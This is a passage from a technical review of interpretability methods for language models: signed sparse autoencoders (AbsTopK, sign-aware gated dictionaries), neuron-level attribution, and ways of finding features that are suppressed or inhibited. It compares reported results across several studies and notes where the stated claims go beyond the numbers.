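For $u = (3, -4, 1, 2, -0.5)$ and $k = 2$, TopK returns $(3, 0, 0, 2, 0)$ and AbsTopK returns $(3, -4, 0, 0, 0)$. The squared distance from $u$ is 17.25 for TopK and 5.25 for AbsTopK. But if the TopK dictionary has separate entries for the positive and negative directions of the second axis, the negative entry has a value of 4. TopK then keeps it, and its squared distance is also 5.25.

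### AbsTopK on four language models

Zhu and colleagues trained all three kinds of dictionary on four models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, using two middle layers of each model. Each dictionary had 16 times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity.

They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The paper says AbsTopK did better than TopK and JumpReLU throughout, but in its results AbsTopK came first in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. Its lead was most consistent on two tests that switch off features tied to one concept and check the effect on separately trained classifiers, where it won all 16 comparisons. On one of these tests, in layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.26 for TopK and 0.28 for JumpReLU.

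Another experiment used single features to steer the models towards safer answers. In the same layer of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered the general knowledge score from 77.3 to 75.9. TopK reached 78.2 on HarmBench and 75.2 on general knowledge. A simple method that takes the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, and so needs labelled examples, reached 80.6 and 75.8. This method had a slightly higher safety score than AbsTopK in the other three layers tested.

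One AbsTopK feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise matching sentences. The method is meant to represent opposites compactly in this way, but the result isn't evidence that anything in the model suppressed "man" when the sentence was about a woman.

### Artificial and real activations

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared TopK and AbsTopK using the same training procedure for both. They used artificial data built from 4,096 known directions, as well as data from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2.

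| Data | TopK error | AbsTopK error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | −29% |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | −15% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | +7% |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | +8% |

The paper's text gives a gain of around 30–40% on artificial data, which is more than these errors support. AbsTopK was worse on both real models, which is the larger problem.

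The artificial data favours AbsTopK by design. The data's coefficients were as likely to be negative as positive, so a non-negative dictionary needed 8,192 entries but had only 4,096. The result therefore can't show how many directions in a language model use both signs. If most features in real activations use only one, that could explain why AbsTopK did worse there.

The conflict with Zhu and colleagues remains, because they also used real activations. Nelson and colleagues suspect differences in training. One possible cause is dead features, which are dictionary entries that never activate. Nelson and colleagues added a term to the training objective to prevent them, while the objective that Zhu and colleagues give for AbsTopK contains only the reconstruction error. If many entries in the TopK dictionaries that Zhu and colleagues trained were dead, AbsTopK would have looked better for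 a reason unrelated to opposites. Nobody has tested this explanation. Sparsity is a less likely cause, because Nelson and colleagues used 40 active features, which is within the range of 10 to 50 that Zhu and colleagues tried on Pythia-70M.

The two studies also disagree on the tests that switch features off. On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK scored lower than TopK on both tests (0.330 against 0.381, and 0.031 against 0.043). Nelson and colleagues suggest that the first test may favour TopK because zero in TopK clearly means that a concept is absent, while zero on a signed axis may be the midpoint between two concepts. Wieciech and colleagues left both tests out of their study because a 2026 audit had cast doubt on their reliability, so neither result is strong evidence.

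AbsTopK's one clear advantage on real activations was consistency between training runs. Nelson and colleagues trained each dictionary with several random seeds, matched features across the runs, and measured how often the matched features were active on the same inputs. On Pythia-160M, the overlap was 0.631 for AbsTopK and 0.398 for TopK, where 1 is perfect agreement. On DINOv2, the two were nearly equal. Consistency matters for circuits because two dictionaries that break the same activation into different features can't both describe the model's mechanism.

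The matching allows features to change sign between runs because the sign of an activation is partly a convention. A negative activation alone is therefore not enough to identify suppression, even in a stable dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to recover some of sparse coding's advantage over a one-step encoder. Their encoder applies AbsTopK five times, feeding each code back in to correct the next. On Pythia-160M this cut the error to 0.148, below TopK's, but the overlap between runs fell to 0.375.

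### Learned thresholds on both sides

AbsTopK always keeps the same number of features. The sign-aware gated autoencoder of Wieciech and colleagues instead learns how far from zero each feature has to be before it counts as active. Without its scaling factors and offsets, the activation of a feature with direction $d$ is

$$a = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } t > \delta^+ \text{ or } t < -\delta^- \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad t = d\cdot(x-b)$$

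With both thresholds at 1, inputs of 3, 0.5 and −2 give activations of 3, 0 and −2. The thresholds determine whether a feature is active but don't shrink its activation, whereas the two-sided version of ReLU would give 2, 0 and −1.

Wieciech and colleagues first let the positive and negative sides have different thresholds and scales, but they now recommend the symmetric version. A single symmetric threshold can reproduce any pair of thresholds if the gate's bias is shifted, and sharing the scale made almost no difference to reconstruction.

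The main experiment tests whether signed features save entries in practice, as they did on the artificial data. It compares a signed dictionary of 16,384 entries with a non-negative gated one of 32,768, at three places in Pythia 1B and three in SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 active features per token, the smaller, signed dictionary explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than the larger one.

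This looks like one signed feature replacing two, but dead features make that interpretation less certain. On Pythia's MLP output, about 74% of the larger dictionary's entries were dead, which left roughly 8,600 in use. Almost all of the signed dictionary's entries were in use, so it had nearly twice as many working features despite having fewer entries in total.

At the same place, with all dictionaries at 32,768 entries, the sign-aware dictionary explained 74.1% of the variance, the non-negative gated one 71.1%, and AbsTopK, which also allows negative values, 66.6%. The non-negative dictionary falls between the two signed ones, so how a dictionary selects its active features matters at least as much as whether it allows negative values. At one site in SmolLM3-3B, the full-size sign-aware dictionary explained essentially none of the variance at this sparsity, but this did not happen in runs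 that periodically reset the thresholds of dead features.

Signed features rarely have two sides that a reader would call opposites, as the blinded comparison of excerpts showed. Wieciech and colleagues explain why with a calculation. Take two equally important features that are never active together, with a cosine similarity of $c \le 0$ between their directions. A dictionary that squeezes both onto one axis loses a fraction

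$$\frac{1+c}{2}$$

of their squared length. Exact opposites ($c = -1$) lose nothing, and perpendicular features lose half. At $c = -0.6$ the loss is only 20%, which may be worth accepting when entries are scarce. One feature in Pythia's attention output responds to "Parent Revolution" on one side and to media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. A rare clear case separates concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

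Even true opposites are hard to represent on one axis when other features are active at the same time. In a toy dataset of opposed pairs, fewer than 5% of pairs shared a single feature as intended once two or more pairs were active together. Real activations have dozens of features active at once.

### Four meanings of a negative activation

Suppose a dictionary for the residual stream has a feature for formal writing, and its activation at some word is −2. This could come about in at least four ways:

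| Possible cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The opposite concept is present | The text is full of slang |
| The concept is absent | Text usually has a formality of 2, which the constant $b$ includes, and this word has none |
| A component suppressed the concept | Earlier layers wrote 4 and a later head wrote −6 |
| An unrelated concept shares the axis | The text mentions a chemical whose direction happens to point the other way |

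Training the dictionary on one head's output instead of the residual stream leaves fewer possible causes of a negative activation, because the activation then describes only what that head wrote. But the activation can still be negative when the head writes nothing. If the head usually writes +2, writing nothing also gives an activation of −2.

Wieciech and colleagues found that raising and lowering the activations of AbsTopK features had nearly opposite effects, as it did for their own signed features, with scores between 0.83 and 0.99 out of 1. So the model responds to both ends of these axes, but these interventions don't show that the model itself ever uses the negative end to suppress something. Showing that requires finding the component that wrote the negative value and checking what it was responding to, as with head 10.7 and "love".

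These studies evaluate the signed dictionaries on reconstruction, stability, labels and steering, but don't run a test of this kind. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Zhu and colleagues couldn't have passed one, because they are at layers 6 and 8, before the negative heads in layers 10 and 11 have written anything. The attention-output dictionary for Pythia 1B is a better candidate if the layer it covers contains one of that model's known heads that lower the score of a repeated name.

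All three studies also trained autoencoders, not transcoders. An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model, so it doesn't supply the edges that would show one feature inhibiting another. Signed activations make opposites more compact, but these results don't show whether they also make inhibition easier to find.

### Tracing circuits on raw neurons

Neurons in models with gated MLPs already have signs, so another option is to skip the dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In one task, the model had to choose between "have" and "has" after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, roughly the same number as with sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons made neurons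 look much worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which need circuits about 100 times larger.

For each neuron, the method multiplies the activation $v$ by the effect of a small change in $v$ on some measure $m$ of the output:

$$A_v = v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Attribution multiplies a neuron's activation by its slope, so it separates the sign of the activation from the sign of its effect. With a slope of −1.5, an activation of −2 has an attribution of +3 and supports the output, while an activation of +2 has an attribution of −3 and works against it. One neuron helps Llama name a state capital through negative activations. Rescaling that neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

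The method found neurons with negative effects, though neurons with positive effects were more common. On addition problems, one neuron in the last layer lowered the output measure when the sum was not divisible by 5. Another had an average attribution of −1.77% when the sum ended in 2 and almost none otherwise.

The output measure is the sum of the five highest logits, so a neuron that lowers all five equally lowers the measure without changing their relative probabilities. The paper's stated rule for choosing neurons on this task would keep only positive attributions, although its results include negative ones. A reader who applies the rule as written would leave the neurons with negative attributions out of the circuit.

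Neuron-level tracing is weaker at detecting what keeps a neuron quiet. To make the calculation linear, Arora and colleagues treat part of the gate as a constant. They write Swish($g$) as $g\,\sigma(g)$, where $\sigma(g)$ lies between 0 and 1, and hold $\sigma(g)$ at its value on the prompt. They also halve the gradient, since the neuron multiplies two readings of the same stream and would otherwise count its activation twice. Suppose one input adds 3 to the gate reading, a second input inhibits it, and the linear reading is 1:

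| Inhibiting input | Activation | True change due to that input | Change that the method attributes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.27 | −3.13 | −0.54 |
| −10 | −0.01 | −2.86 | −0.005 |

The more firmly an input closes the gate, the closer $\sigma(g)$ is to zero and the less credit the input receives, so the method barely detects the strongest inhibition.

Arora and colleagues' paired-prompt version recovers part of this by replacing $v$ in the formula with the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. Suppose a neuron favours "has", so its slope on the preference for "have" is −1. If its activation is 2 after a singular noun and 0 after a plural one, its attribution on the plural sentence is (0 − 2) × (−1) = +2, so its inactivity counts as support for "have". Like any contrast between prompts, this doesn't show whether something inhibited the neuron or nothing excited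 it.

The study comes closest to testing a known suppressive circuit with the name task in the *MIB* benchmark. On this task, the attribution method found circuits whose preference for the right name was very close to the full model's, with an average gap of 0.01. But the test used whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the score doesn't measure whether the circuits contained anything like S-inhibition heads.

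Groups of neurons may be easier to interpret than single ones. Shafran and colleagues (2025) find such groups with *semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation*, which Arora and colleagues mention as compatible with their own method. It approximates a table of MLP activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, as a product:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, and its entries can be positive or negative. For example, a feature might combine +1 of one neuron with −2 of another, so a coefficient of 3 gives activations of 3 and −6. The factorisation keeps the signs of the neurons within a feature. But as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the coefficients in $Y$ cannot be negative, so opposites still need two features and an inhibited feature still has a coefficient of zero.

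### Searching for features that one ablation would switch on

None of these methods lists the features that would have been active without inhibition. The search that Ameisen and colleagues proposed is aimed at exactly those, and it works with a non-negative transcoder. It looks for an active source $s$ and an inactive target $t$ for which removing the edge $A_{s\to t}$ would lift the target's input $h_t$ past its threshold $\theta_t$:

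$$h_t \le \theta_t < h_t - A_{s\to t}$$

Only a negative edge can satisfy this condition, so a feature that is silent for lack of excitation never qualifies.

Most of the numbers are already available, because the encoder computes $h_t$ for every feature before applying the threshold. But tracing the edges backwards from each inactive feature would take millions of passes on a dictionary the size of Haiku's. It would take much less computation to start from the active features, a few hundred per token, and follow what each one writes forward to all later encoders at once.

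The search would also return false alarms, because removing a strong feature may switch on unrelated ones through accidental weights. A candidate should therefore noticeably affect the output once active, and it should activate when researchers remove the source from the original model. If they let attention respond to the removal, they can also see whether redirected attention strengthens or weakens the effect.

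Researchers could find targets with more than one inhibitor by removing a whole group of similar features at a time. They already form such groups when they draw a graph. The question about Michael Jordan would be a good first test because the right answer is known. Removing the "known answer" group should make the "can't answer" features more active.

The same search could run on raw neurons if it let the gate change when recomputing each activation. In the example with an inhibiting input of −10, removing that input would raise the neuron's activation from −0.01 to 2.86, but the calculation with the gate frozen puts the change at 0.005.
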